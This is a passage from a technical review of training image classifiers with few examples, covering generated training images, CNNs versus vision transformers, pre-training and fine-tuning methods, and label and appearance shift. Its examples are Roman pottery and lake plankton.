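| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer models produce more attractive pictures, but their pictures of a class resemble each other too much. Many show one clearly visible object in the centre, against a plain or blurred background. A network can easily learn to classify such pictures without learning to handle the variety of real ones.

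Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this with two quantities. Density is high when many generated images are very similar to real ones, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image close to them. A model that perfectly reproduces one typical goldfish a thousand times has high density and low coverage. Several of the models with the worst training results had this combination.

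Detailed captions helped, especially with newer models, but a language model wrote them by describing real training images. Fine texture barely improved. Part of the loss comes from the way these models compress images. Compressing and decompressing real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%. For networks that used only the finest detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

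These networks never trained on real images, so the results don't rule out pre-training on generated images before fine-tuning on real ones. The Blender2 pots would also have looked almost useless if networks had been trained on them alone.

Small datasets need a different approach because they contain too few real images for a generator to learn the full variety of a class. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) adapted a recent model, FLUX.2-dev, to about 50 real images of a rare class, once for cracks in magnetic tiles and once for an abnormality in chest X-rays. They then trained a ResNet-18, already pre-trained on ImageNet, to detect the rare class, varying the number of generated images per real image.

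| Generated images per real one | Tiles: F1 | Tiles: PR-AUC | X-rays: F1 | X-rays: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.407 | 0.848 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| 20 | 0.235 | 0.311 | 0.537 | 0.741 |
| Generated only | 0.310 | 0.375 | 0.439 | 0.738 |

F1 depends on the threshold above which the network reports a defect. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, takes all thresholds into account, so it measures how well the network ranks images with the defect above those without it.

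On the tiles, both F1 and PR-AUC improved, so the network learned something about cracks from the generated images. On the X-rays, F1 more than tripled with four generated images per real one, but PR-AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.68, which means the network became worse at ranking abnormal X-rays above normal ones. Without generated images, it found only 13% of the abnormal X-rays, probably because it rarely labelled any X-ray abnormal. Adding hundreds of positive examples changed the class frequencies in training and made it use that label more often. Lowering the decision threshold might have achieved much of the F1 gain without a generator.

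Dushenev and colleagues conclude that generated images work best as a supplement to real ones. That holds for F1 on the X-rays, but on the tiles the network trained without any real cracks did best on both measures. With about 50 real examples, such differences could easily be noise. Adding more generated images did not always help. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) warns that indiscriminate use of generated images can make a classifier generalise less well.

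Text-to-image models have particular trouble with unusual viewpoints. For an aerial survey of muskoxen, *Lacking Data?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to generate 200 pictures of a herd from above in winter, and only one was usable. The prompt had been written for an older model, DALL-E 2, and a better prompt or a later model might do better. But a text-to-image model still has to infer the camera angle from the prompt, whereas a renderer lets the user set it exactly.

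Using a generator to make renders look more realistic may not help much. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) cites a project in which training on the refined images gave no better results on real data than training on the plain Blender renders. For objects that a generator does not know, the paper proposes a compromise: mask the rendered object and let the generator change only the rest of the scene. Images of pots on blue cloth contain little else to change, but the method could be useful for photographs taken at excavations.

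Generators that build 3D shapes would suit a museum without drawings better, because their output can be rendered from any side. TRELLIS's score of 86.8 shows that this can work for industrial parts. However, TRELLIS has to estimate whatever the photographs don't show, and Araya-Martinez and colleagues advise checking generated shapes against measurements where exact geometry matters, which it does a great deal for Dr35 and Dr36.

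A generator adapted to four Dr35 pots has learned only from those pots and from photographs in general. It can vary the light and the background, but it cannot determine which proportions a fifth Dr35 could have. Specialists made the handbook drawings with knowledge of many other pots, so the drawings contain information that the training set lacks. Rendering such drawings is the better first choice for a collection that has them. A museum that uses a generator should adapt it only to the training objects of each partition, since a generator that has learned from test pots can leak information about them into the training set.

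## Comparing architectures, pre-trained weights and fine-tuning methods

With ImageNet weights, the best and worst networks in the pottery study differed by about 17 points, roughly as much as synthetic pre-training could add to a single network. This difference suggests that a museum should choose its architecture carefully, although the networks in most comparisons also differ in pre-training data, training settings or image size, which can matter more than architecture.

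### What each design assumes

CNNs are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A typical filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights, which the network reuses at all 50,176 positions of a 224-pixel image. Using separate weights at every position would take about 1.35 million, and the network would have to learn to detect an edge separately at each one. Later layers combine neighbouring outputs, so two layers of such filters cover 5 by 5 pixels, and only deep layers cover a whole pot.

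A vision transformer assumes much less. It typically cuts the same image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a matrix of learned weights. For attention, each patch i uses its current features to compute three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d),

where d is the length of the keys. The new features of patch i are the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by aᵢⱼ.

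This formula does not depend on where the patches are. If someone shuffled the patches in an image of a pot, each patch would get the same result as before, although the pot's profile would be gone. Transformers therefore add a position embedding, a list of numbers for each place in the grid, and usually learn these numbers too. The network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours and whether that matters.

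This freedom helps when there are millions of training images, because the network can learn relations that a CNN's design makes hard to learn, such as the link between the rim and the foot of a pot. With only a few hundred images, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and most of them rely on accidental features.

### Training from scratch on few images

Roberts, John and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data*, tested how much a transformer gains from a stronger built-in assumption. Their spectral transformer describes each image v by its similarity to a fixed list of patterns w₁, w₂, …, rather than dividing it into patches. It computes one number sᵢ = v·wᵢ for each pattern, and attention then works on these numbers. The patterns can be waves of increasing frequency or principal components, which are the patterns that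 account for most of the variation between the training images. They are ordered from coarse to fine, and pattern i starts with a weight of 1/i, which training can adjust.

One experiment estimated people's ages from brain scans. The researchers split a sample into five parts, trained each network from scratch on four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. The table shows the average error in years. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13 to 14 years.

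| People in the sample | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN with attention | 9.04 | 7.95 | 6.63 | 6.11 | 5.20 |
| Standard vision transformer | 10.86 | 9.39 | 7.95 | 6.30 | 5.05 |
| Spectral transformer | 7.64 | 7.05 | 6.20 | 5.88 | 5.23 |

The standard transformer was almost two years behind the CNN with the smallest sample and caught up as the sample grew, as expected if it has to learn what is built into the CNN. The spectral transformer was ahead with samples of up to 200 people, then lost its advantage with larger ones.

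A second experiment, which predicted sex from brain scans, fits this pattern less well. The score was the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random scan from one class above a random scan from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The CNN and the standard transformer were about equal with up to 100 scans, but with all 566, the CNN reached 0.898 and the transformer only 0.734. A transformer's disadvantage can therefore grow as scans are added before it shrinks. The spectral transformer again did best with 25 and 50 scans, but with 200 or more, even logistic regression on the same principal components beat it.

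Fixed patterns that span the whole image work only if the same position shows comparable content in every image. This is roughly true of brain scans and of pots photographed from the side, centred and scaled, but not of a collection that mixes side, overhead and upside-down views. Roberts and colleagues offer versions for less aligned images, including one that applies the patterns to small overlapping blocks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that version beat a comparable patch-based transformer by only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC.

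Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Classification Methods*, compared 21 networks on microscope pictures of microorganisms. Their dataset, EMDS-6, has 21 classes with 40 pictures each, split into 15 for training, 10 for validation and 15 for testing. They don't mention pre-training, and the low scores are consistent with training from scratch. The table shows some of the networks' average accuracy over three random splits, compared with 4.8% for random guessing.

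| Network | Original pictures | With rotated and mirrored copies |
|---|---|---|
| Xception (CNN) | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| MobileNet v2 (CNN) | 34.5% | 44.8% |
| Inception v3 (CNN) | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| VGG16 (CNN) | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 33.4% | 34.6% |
| ViT (transformer) | 33.2% | 30.7% |
| T2T-ViT (transformer) | 29.1% | 29.1% |

On the original pictures, two of the three transformers performed about as well as the CNNs Inception v3 and ResNet-50. The CNNs did better only after Zhao and colleagues added rotated and mirrored copies to the training set. They suggest that transformers rely on global information, which such copies hardly change. They did not test this explanation, and the training settings could be the cause instead.

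Those settings strongly affected accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues varied only the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the weights) and the number of pictures per step, Xception's accuracy ranged from 14% to 51% and ViT's from 3% to 31%. The setting the paper lists as standard gave Xception 30% in this experiment, ten points less than in the main comparison. That gap is larger than most of the differences between networks in the table. Either the listed learning rate is a misprint or the results vary a great deal between runs.

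With the best setting for each, Xception led ViT by 20 points, so tuning widened the gap. Both models' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers compared the settings on the test pictures. Still, the CNN's lead is too large to dismiss, and a CNN is the safer choice when training has to start from scratch on a few hundred pictures.

### Tuning, image size and training recipe

Brigato and colleagues showed how easily poor tuning can make a new method look good. They compared ten methods designed for small datasets with an ordinary CNN trained with cross-entropy, all without pre-training. Their five datasets covered small everyday photographs, birds, skin lesions, satellite images and medieval handwriting, mostly with 50 training images per class. For every method and dataset, they tried 100 or 250 combinations of settings and kept the one that performed best on validation images.

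With the settings usual for large datasets, the ordinary CNN had an average accuracy of 57.7%, worse than all ten specialized methods. After tuning it reached 70.2%, and only one method clearly beat it. The tuned settings used small batches, low learning rates and a much stronger penalty on large weights. On the bird dataset, an earlier paper had reported 51.9% for the ordinary CNN and 67.6% for its own method. Brigato and colleagues tuned the ordinary CNN and got 70.8%.

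Harmonic Networks was the only clear winner, at 74.0%. It is a CNN that builds its filters from fixed cosine waves and learns only how to combine them. The spectral transformer works on a similar principle. Fixing part of the network before training therefore helped both a CNN and a transformer when data were scarce, although the advantage over a well-tuned standard network was modest.

Image size made a bigger difference than most of the special methods. Brigato and colleagues trained the ordinary CNN on 224-pixel images and then on 448-pixel ones. The second stage raised accuracy from 71.4 to 80.6% on the birds and from 75.3 to 81.5% on the handwriting, but brought no substantial benefit on the skin lesions. Part of the gain may come from the additional training, since the second stage doubled the number of passes through the data. But fine detail clearly matters for some classes, and larger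 images give a network an advantage unrelated to its architecture.

Differences in image size complicate the pottery ranking. Inception v3 was the most accurate of the four networks after every kind of pre-training, but it received 299-pixel images, while the others received 224-pixel images, which have a little over half as many pixels. It led the second-best network by 5 points with ImageNet weights and by 4 after the best synthetic pre-training, and image size alone could explain a lead that large. Running Inception v3 on 224-pixel images would show whether it does.

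Núñez Jareño and colleagues trained VGG19, the least accurate network, with a learning rate one tenth as high as the others', which they chose after some initial exploration. They had too few pots to tune each network properly, so it is unknown how well VGG19 could have done. The ranking of the middle networks depends on the class frequencies. With ImageNet weights, ResNet50 v2 was more accurate than MobileNet v2 when all classes counted equally, but less accurate at the museum's class frequencies.

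After the best synthetic pre-training, the gap between the best and worst networks fell from about 17 points to 8, partly because VGG19 had started with the most errors. Núñez Jareño and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as a result, because the dataset is small and the range of shapes is limited.

A cleaner comparison has to change one thing at a time. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *CNS-Bench* with more than 40 ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make about 192,000 pictures of objects from 100 classes, gradually changing the weather (such as snow or fog) or the style (such as a cartoon or a plush toy). An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the right class.

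For each kind of change, they added up how much a network's error rate rose above its rate on the unchanged pictures, over all levels s of the change, and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

Σₛ (error at level s − error at level 0) / Σₛ (AlexNet's error at level s − AlexNet's error at level 0).

A network that loses half as much accuracy as AlexNet scores 0.5, so lower is better. The table shows averages over all 14 changes.

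| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | ImageNet labels | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt (newer CNN) | ImageNet labels | 0.686 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels, older recipe | 0.926 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels, newer recipe (DeiT3) | 0.610 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels of the larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.722 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet without labels (DINO), then with labels | 0.636 |

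The transformer was the least robust network in the table with the older recipe and the most robust with the newer one. The difference of 0.32 between the two recipes is more than twice the difference between the older-recipe transformer and ResNet-152. Someone who tested only one recipe would have reached a conclusion about transformers that is inconsistent with the results from the other.

Self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from images without labels, also helped more than additional labelled images. VMamba, a network that processes the image as a sequence without attention, did best of the comparable designs, with 0.574. The rankings also depended on how strong the change was. For painted images, ViT with the older recipe lost less accuracy than the other networks when the change was weak and more when it was strong.

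These networks were all trained on the full ImageNet dataset, so their scores are weak evidence of how much data each design needs. But the scores do make it less surprising that architecture had little effect in the gearbox and unusual-pose experiments, where all the networks were extensively pre-trained.

### How much pre-training helps

For most small datasets, pre-trained weights improve accuracy more, and more reliably, than a special architecture does. When Brigato and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights, its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.9% on skin lesions. On satellite images it rose from 90.6% to 94.2%, even though the pre-trained network could use only three of the 13 colour bands. Accuracy also rose from 70.2% to 75.2% on medieval handwriting, which looks nothing like ImageNet.

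Pre-training improved ResNet-50's results on all three datasets. Brigato and colleagues present the handwriting dataset as a case where pre-training falls short, because Harmonic Networks trained from scratch reached 77.3%, but that comparison changes both the architecture and the starting weights.

Newer work on medical scans found that pre-training helped both CNNs and transformers. *nnFoundation* (2026) pre-trained one of each on three-dimensional scans and reported that the pre-trained CNN outlined organs and other structures better than the same network trained from scratch. With only ten training cases, the gain averaged three points on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap. Pre-training also made the networks more robust to realistic changes in the scans.

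Pre-training does not protect against every change. Roberts and colleagues compared their spectral transformer, trained from scratch, with a network pre-trained on scans from UK Biobank, a large medical collection, and added increasing noise to the test scans. The pre-trained network was better on clean and mildly noisy scans. When the noise was as strong as the signal, it was no better than guessing, while the spectral transformer kept an AUC above 0.74.

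### Robustness with a few thousand training images

The most direct evidence on robustness and scarce data dates from 2023. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned pre-trained networks on small parts of three datasets and tested them under familiar and changed conditions:

- For ImageNet, they trained on 1, 5 or about 13 images per class and tested on five other collections, which include sketches, sculptures and household objects in odd positions.
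- For iWildCam, they trained on about 1,400, 13,000 or 26,000 pictures of 182 animal species from wildlife cameras and tested on cameras in other places.
- For Camelyon, they trained on 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 microscope images of tissue with or without tumours and tested on images from another hospital.

The smallest sets are about as large as the training set in a pottery partition, which has roughly 1,200 photographs. But the pottery photographs show only 36 objects, so these tests are still easier in that respect.

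For each network, Singh and colleagues froze the pre-trained weights and trained a new classifier on top. The table shows accuracy first under familiar conditions and then under changed ones, averaged over the three training-set sizes. For iWildCam and Camelyon, every class counts equally.

| Network and pre-training | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, MSN | 59.0%, 21.5% | 26.4%, 20.0% | 83.6%, 75.7% |
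| ViT-S, DINO | 53.8%, 19.1% | 24.8%, 19.8% | 88.1%, 85.1% |
| ViT-B, MSN | 61.4%, 22.8% | 24.8%, 19.7% | 86.4%, 78.8% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 56.7%, 22.0% | 27.4%, 19.8% | 86.9%, 84.3% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | – | 22.3%, 18.6% | 83.4%, 83.2% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k labels | – | 16.8%, 16.9% | 85.2%, 81.1% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 50.8%, 27.5% | 23.8%, 19.1% | 84.9%, 77.3% |
| CLIP without training images | 67.9%, 57.4% | 9.7%, 16.8% | 50.5%, 51.6% |

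MSN and DINO are self-supervised methods. MSN trains a network to give matching outputs for an image and a copy of it with some patches hidden. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S.

Singh and colleagues found that self-supervised transformers generally did better than both CNNs of similar size and networks pre-trained with labels. There were exceptions, such as ViT-B with MSN, which was more than four points worse on images from the other hospital than the same network pre-trained with ImageNet labels.

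No network was best on all three datasets. MSN did better on ImageNet, while DINO did better on Camelyon, where the smaller DINO network was slightly better than the larger one on images from the other hospital. The evidence from iWildCam is weaker, because the four self-supervised transformers differed by only 0.3 points on new cameras, well within the variation between runs.

More pre-training data didn't always help either. ImageNet-21k has many more images than the common version of ImageNet, but the network pre-trained on it did worse on new cameras and at the other hospital. CLIP was pre-trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts. With only the class names and no further training images, it was far ahead of every other network on the changed versions of ImageNet. Training a classifier on a few ImageNet pictures cut its accuracy on those versions from 57.4 to 27.5%. On tissue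 images, CLIP with only the class names was no better than guessing. Roman pottery forms are probably closer to the tissue images, because few captions on the internet name forms such as Dr35.

### Four ways to adapt a pre-trained network

How a network is adapted to the small dataset also affects how much of its robustness it keeps. The simplest method is feature extraction, also called linear probing or using frozen features. It trains only a final layer, which turns the network's features f into class scores Wf + b. For Inception v3 and nine pottery classes, W has 18,432 weights, while the rest of the network has millions.

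Freezing the pre-trained weights might preserve robustness because training then leaves the features of a pot that is broken or seen from above unchanged. If the pre-trained network computes similar features for a bowl seen from two angles, training on four bowls cannot change that. But the final layer can still rely on features that happen to separate the training pots. If the frozen features hardly differ between Dr35 and Dr36, no final layer will separate the two reliably.

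Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the network can develop new features for the task. The danger is that it adapts them only to the conditions in the training photographs. For one photograph, the cross-entropy changes with the features at the rate

Wᵀ(p − y),

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training moves the features in the opposite direction. At the start, W consists of random numbers and p is mostly wrong, so the first steps are large and push the features in more or less random directions. Later steps repair the damage for photographs like those in the training set. Nothing repairs it for overhead views if the training set contains none.

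LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) avoids these first steps:

1. Freeze the pre-trained network and train the final layer until it works well.
2. Unfreeze everything and continue training, usually with a low learning rate.

When the second stage begins, p is already close to y for most training photographs, so p − y is small and the features change less. By then, W also points in useful directions. The method takes little more computation than full fine-tuning, but the network can still gradually overfit to the training objects if the second stage runs too long.

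WiSE-FT allows the weights to change and then moves them part of the way back. If w₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and w₁ for those after it, the final network uses

(1 − α)w₀ + αw₁,

often with α = 0.5. This works best if fine-tuning has changed the weights only moderately. The scores of the averaged network are then close to the average of the two networks' scores. Suppose that, for an unusual view, the original network scores the correct class 3 points above its nearest rival, and the fine-tuned network scores it 1 point below. The average is 1 point above, so the answer is correct. For a familiar view, the original might be 1 point below and the fine-tuned network 5 above, which averages to 2 above. The averaged network can therefore be right in both cases, and it takes no longer to run than a single network.

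Results on the full ImageNet dataset fit this reasoning. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which also tests newer methods, lists the following accuracies for CLIP. Accuracy under changed conditions is averaged over new photographs, sketches and artistic renditions.

| Version of CLIP | Familiar images | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.4% | 62.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 60.4% |
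| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 66.6% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 9 points on new photographs similar to those in ImageNet but lowered it by 12 on artistic renditions, so the average combines two opposite effects. WiSE-FT recovered most of the loss on renditions. Fine-tuning evidently helps with small changes and can reduce accuracy with large ones, so its effect may differ between damaged pots and new intact ones.

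### What happens to these methods when data are scarce

Singh and colleagues tested LP-FT, WiSE-FT and several other methods on their small training sets. They counted a method as an improvement only if it passed two tests, because a network can become more robust simply by becoming more accurate in general. They first fitted a curve that predicts accuracy under changed conditions from accuracy x under familiar ones:

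β(x) = σ(w · ln[x/(1 − x)] + b),

where σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy under changed conditions minus β(x). Relative robustness is the same accuracy minus that of a reference network, in this case ViT-B with MSN. If networks with 60% under familiar conditions usually get 25% under changed ones, a network with 60% and 30% has an effective robustness of 5 points. If the reference network gets 32%, its relative robustness is −2 points, and the method does not count as an improvement.

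On ImageNet, most methods passed both tests with few images. With MSN weights, LP-FT failed only at about 13 images per class. On iWildCam, the methods often raised accuracy on new cameras when applied to MSN weights, but by no more than the curve predicted from their higher overall accuracy. On Camelyon, methods that helped with the full dataset did not help with 15,000 images.

WiSE-FT applied to CLIP was the only method that passed both tests on all three datasets and at every size. LP-FT with the same weights did not, and with all the iWildCam data, its accuracy on new cameras was about 11 points lower than that of WiSE-FT.

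The support for averaging weights comes only from ImageNet and iWildCam. The Camelyon result used α = 1, which must mean the fine-tuned weights alone, with no averaging, because CLIP without fine-tuning was no better than guessing on that dataset. Averaging can also reduce accuracy. MSN has no text labels to start from, so Singh and colleagues averaged its weights after the two stages of LP-FT. With all the iWildCam data, this lowered accuracy on new cameras by almost 6 points compared with the reference network, while LP-FT alone hardly changed it.

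A pottery study would face the same difficulty, because w₀ has to include a usable classifier for the nine forms. It could train the final layer first, as Singh and colleagues did for MSN, or start from a network pre-trained on rendered pots. Trying several values of α takes almost no compute, but choosing between them requires validation photographs taken under the changed conditions, such as overhead views. Validation on side views alone would tend to favour the fine-tuned weights. With two validation pots per class, the choice would be so noisy that a fixed value of 0.5 is probably better.

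A related method, Model Soups, fine-tunes a network several times with different settings and averages the resulting weights. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) credits it with improving robustness without extra computation at inference. However, Singh and colleagues found that it failed when applied to CLIP on Camelyon with 3,000 and 15,000 images.

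### Results with DINOv3

Newer pre-trained networks make frozen features more attractive. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its largest network, with seven billion weights, reached an average accuracy of 93.0% on twelve datasets with frozen features and a linear classifier. It classified 99.7% of flowers and 88.2% of aircraft correctly. The paper calls these datasets small, but one of them, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images. The test images were also taken under conditions like those in the training images, so the results show that the features are informative but don't measure their robustness.

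Whether fine-tuning improves on frozen features seems to depend on the task and the amount of data. In *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which classifies infrastructure in satellite images, fine-tuned networks did better than frozen ones. With only 30% of the training data, a fine-tuned DINOv3 was the best of the networks tested. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), which looks for manipulated areas in photographs, full fine-tuning on 5,123 images was unstable for the two smaller versions of DINOv3, and their average F1 scores were only 0.22 and 0.11. The robotics study described earlier had a similar problem with older networks and few objects.

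DINOv3 can lose its advantage over training from scratch when there are extremely few training images. *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) trained networks to mark cracks in sound images of borehole walls. DINOv3 was best with 20 or more training images, and with 40 it did better than any network trained from scratch on 80. But a CNN trained from scratch beat it with five images, and a transformer trained from scratch beat it with ten. On the related task of locating one type of fracture, DINOv3 was best at every training set size. Sound images look very different from the photographs DINOv3 was pre-trained on, so this is a harder test than pottery would be.

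None of these DINOv3 studies varied the number of distinct objects while testing on new views or damage. For a collection like the museum's, frozen DINOv3 features with a well-tuned final layer are a sensible starting point, because they are quick to compute and training only the final layer reduces the risk of overfitting to a few pots. LP-FT is the natural next step, but it is worth keeping only if it does better on new pots, including pots photographed from above or badly broken, across the same object-level splits.

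## When class frequencies and appearance change together

Whatever changes class frequencies often changes the objects' appearance too. If a museum receives finds from a kitchen instead of a cemetery, more of the pots may be large bowls, and more of the bowls may be broken. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of the COVID-19 epidemic, when the share of positive tests changed along with treatments, the ages of those infected and the virus itself.

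Most corrections deal with only one of these changes. Estimators of class frequency assume that each class looks the same as before, while many methods for changed appearance work well only if the mix of classes is stable. It therefore helps to find out how much each change contributes before correcting anything.

### Separating the two effects

If only the class frequencies change (pure label shift), accuracy should equal the average of the old per-class recalls, weighted by the new class frequencies. If the measured accuracy is lower than this by more than chance would explain, the appearance of the classes has changed.

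In an invented example, a network recognises 90% of cups and 70% of bowls, so its accuracy is 80% when the two are equally common. In a new delivery, 70% of the pots are bowls and the rest are cups, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76%. A specialist labels the delivery and finds that the network got 66% right. The change in frequencies accounts for four of the 14 percentage points lost, and the change in appearance accounts for the other ten.

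This division depends somewhat on which effect is calculated first. Suppose the recalls in the delivery were 87% for cups and 57% for bowls. At the old, equal frequencies, accuracy would then be 72%, so one could also attribute eight points of the drop to appearance and six to the frequencies. The two effects overlap because bowls became both more common and harder to recognise.

The old recalls must be free of leakage, or the shortfall will look like appearance shift even if the new pots are just like the old ones. Comparing the recall of each class also helps, since a rise in one and a fall in another can leave accuracy at its expected value. The sample also has to be large enough. With 50 labelled pots and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a ten-point shortfall could be chance. With 200 pots, the standard error is about 3 points.

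### Ten days of lake plankton

Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, used this test to find out why plankton classifiers do worse in use than in the laboratory. Their main dataset has 29,499 images in 35 classes, taken by a camera three metres deep in Greifensee, a Swiss lake. They used 80% of the images for training, 5% for validation and 15% for testing. They then labelled up to 1,000 images from each of ten other days, which they chose at random while avoiding algal blooms.

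All the images came from the same camera at the same depth and station, so the study is a mild test, without the changes of equipment or place that a museum would often face. The dataset is not small in the sense used here, because the team took the pictures six seconds apart to avoid photographing the same organism twice.

A MobileNet, a small CNN, correctly classified 92% of the familiar plankton test images but only 77% of those from the ten new days. Accuracy on the new days was consistently lower than expected from the model's recall for each class on the familiar images and the new class frequencies. This shortfall was about as large as the whole drop, so the main cause was appearance shift. However, the days with the most unusual class frequencies also tended to have the most unusual-looking plankton, so the two changes were not fully independent.

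The familiar test images were drawn at random from the main dataset, so many of them probably came from the same days as training images. The ten separate days are the fairer test for a classifier that will process images from future days, for the same reason that the object-level split is fairer.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading on one of those days. It was high because most of the images were filaments, which the network recognised well, but the network did poorly on many of the rarer classes.

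Cut-off and blurred organisms were about as common on the new days as before, so poor pictures do not explain the drop. Chen and colleagues then compared 67 measurable properties of the images, such as brightness and roundness. They sorted the old and new images into bins for each property and compared the shares pᵢ and qᵢ in each bin with the Hellinger distance,

√[ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² / 2 ],

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. F1 fell further where the overall distance was larger. Changes in colour, shape, size and orientation all had some connection with the loss, but no single property stood out. The distance can also be calculated without labels, but it then gave only a rough forecast of the loss in F1 and did not work for accuracy.

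### What helped on the new days

The researchers tried seven remedies. The table shows the effect of three of them on BEiT, a vision transformer, with the images from all ten days combined. The last column is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity,

Σ |estimated count − true count| / Σ (estimated count + true count),

which here equals the smallest share of images that would have to change label for the class counts to be right.

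| Remedies | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Error in counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 78.2% | 67.3% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble | 82.1% | 70.4% | 8.5% |
| Rotated copies | 79.5% | 70.2% | 11.1% |
| Targeted augmentation | 79.3% | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| Ensemble, rotated copies | 82.4% | 71.4% | 8.5% |
| Ensemble, targeted augmentation | 81.8% | 75.1% | 8.8% |
| Rotated copies, targeted augmentation | 81.2% | 74.6% | 9.6% |
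| All three | 82.9% | 76.1% | 8.6% |

The largest gain in accuracy came from an ensemble of three BEiT networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. Taking the geometric mean of their probabilities worked slightly better than taking the ordinary average, perhaps because a very low probability from one network then counts for more. For example, if two networks give class A 90% and class B 10%, while the third gives A 1% and B 99%, the ordinary average is 60% for A and 40% for B. The geometric means are 0.20 for A and 0.21 for B, which puts B slightly ahead.

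Targeted augmentation alters the training images in the properties that were linked to the loss. It randomly varied colour, blur, position, size and perspective. Adding it to the ensemble left accuracy about the same but raised macro-F1 by almost five points, so it mainly helped the rarer classes. It outperformed simpler kinds of augmentation only on images from the new days, so someone comparing the schemes on the familiar test images would have had no reason to pick it.

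Averaging over rotated copies means classifying each test image at several angles and averaging the probabilities. Four angles provided most of the benefit. Plankton drift past the camera in any orientation, so a rotated picture is as realistic as the original, which would not be true of a pot photographed from the side. With all three remedies, the program processes each image twelve times.

The choice among the eight architectures mattered less than the three remedies. Transformers generally did better than CNNs on the new days, but no network was best on every day. Without the remedies, BEiT was only about one percentage point more accurate than the MobileNet, so most of the improvement from 77% to 83% came from the remedies.

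Rescaling the colours of new images to match the training images did not help, even though variation in colour saturation was among the properties linked to the loss. The best combination still made many errors between rotifers and "unknown", two classes that each contain many different shapes. Some of these may not be errors, because an image that the specialists could not identify may show a rotifer.

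The 83% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose the architecture and remedies using the same ten days of data on which they measured it. They note that this makes it a validation result. Even so, the remedies recovered only about six of the 15 lost points.

The seventh remedy was to leave uncertain images unlabelled. When the best model labelled only images for which its predicted probability was at least 50%, it labelled 86% of them, and average precision rose from 78 to 85%. With a threshold of 90%, it labelled 63% of the images with a precision of 92%. Average recall fell from 82 to 64%, because every rejected image counts as missed. This remedy could work well for a museum, where a specialist can look at the rejected photographs.

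### Why adjusted counts failed

Ecologists often need only the number of organisms in each class, and these counts can be fairly accurate even when many labels are wrong, because some errors cancel out. In the first row of the table, almost 22% of the labels are wrong, but relabeling only about 12% of the images would correct the counts.

Rohan, Shayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI-Driven Phytoplankton Event Detection from Image Classification*, found the same with 77,271 plankton images from the Gulf of Naples. They estimated what share of the images belonged to eight chosen groups in sampling sessions kept out of training. Their estimates differed from the specialists' figures by 4.3 percentage points on average, with a correlation of 0.97. They used a second dataset, from Swedish waters, only to test the labelling of single images, so their results don't show whether such estimates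 remain reliable in another region.

Adjusted counts are meant to remove the error that remains in a class's count when false positives and false negatives do not cancel out. They apply the confusion-matrix correction for label shift to one class at a time. The corrected share for a class is (c − f) / (r − f), where c is the share of all images given that class's label, r is the recall, and f is the share of images from other classes given that label.

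Chen and colleagues compared plain counting with this method and with two methods that add up probabilities. Plain counting ranked second on both error measures, and no other method beat it on both. They attribute this to the change in appearance, because adjusted counts rely on recalls and error rates measured before that change.

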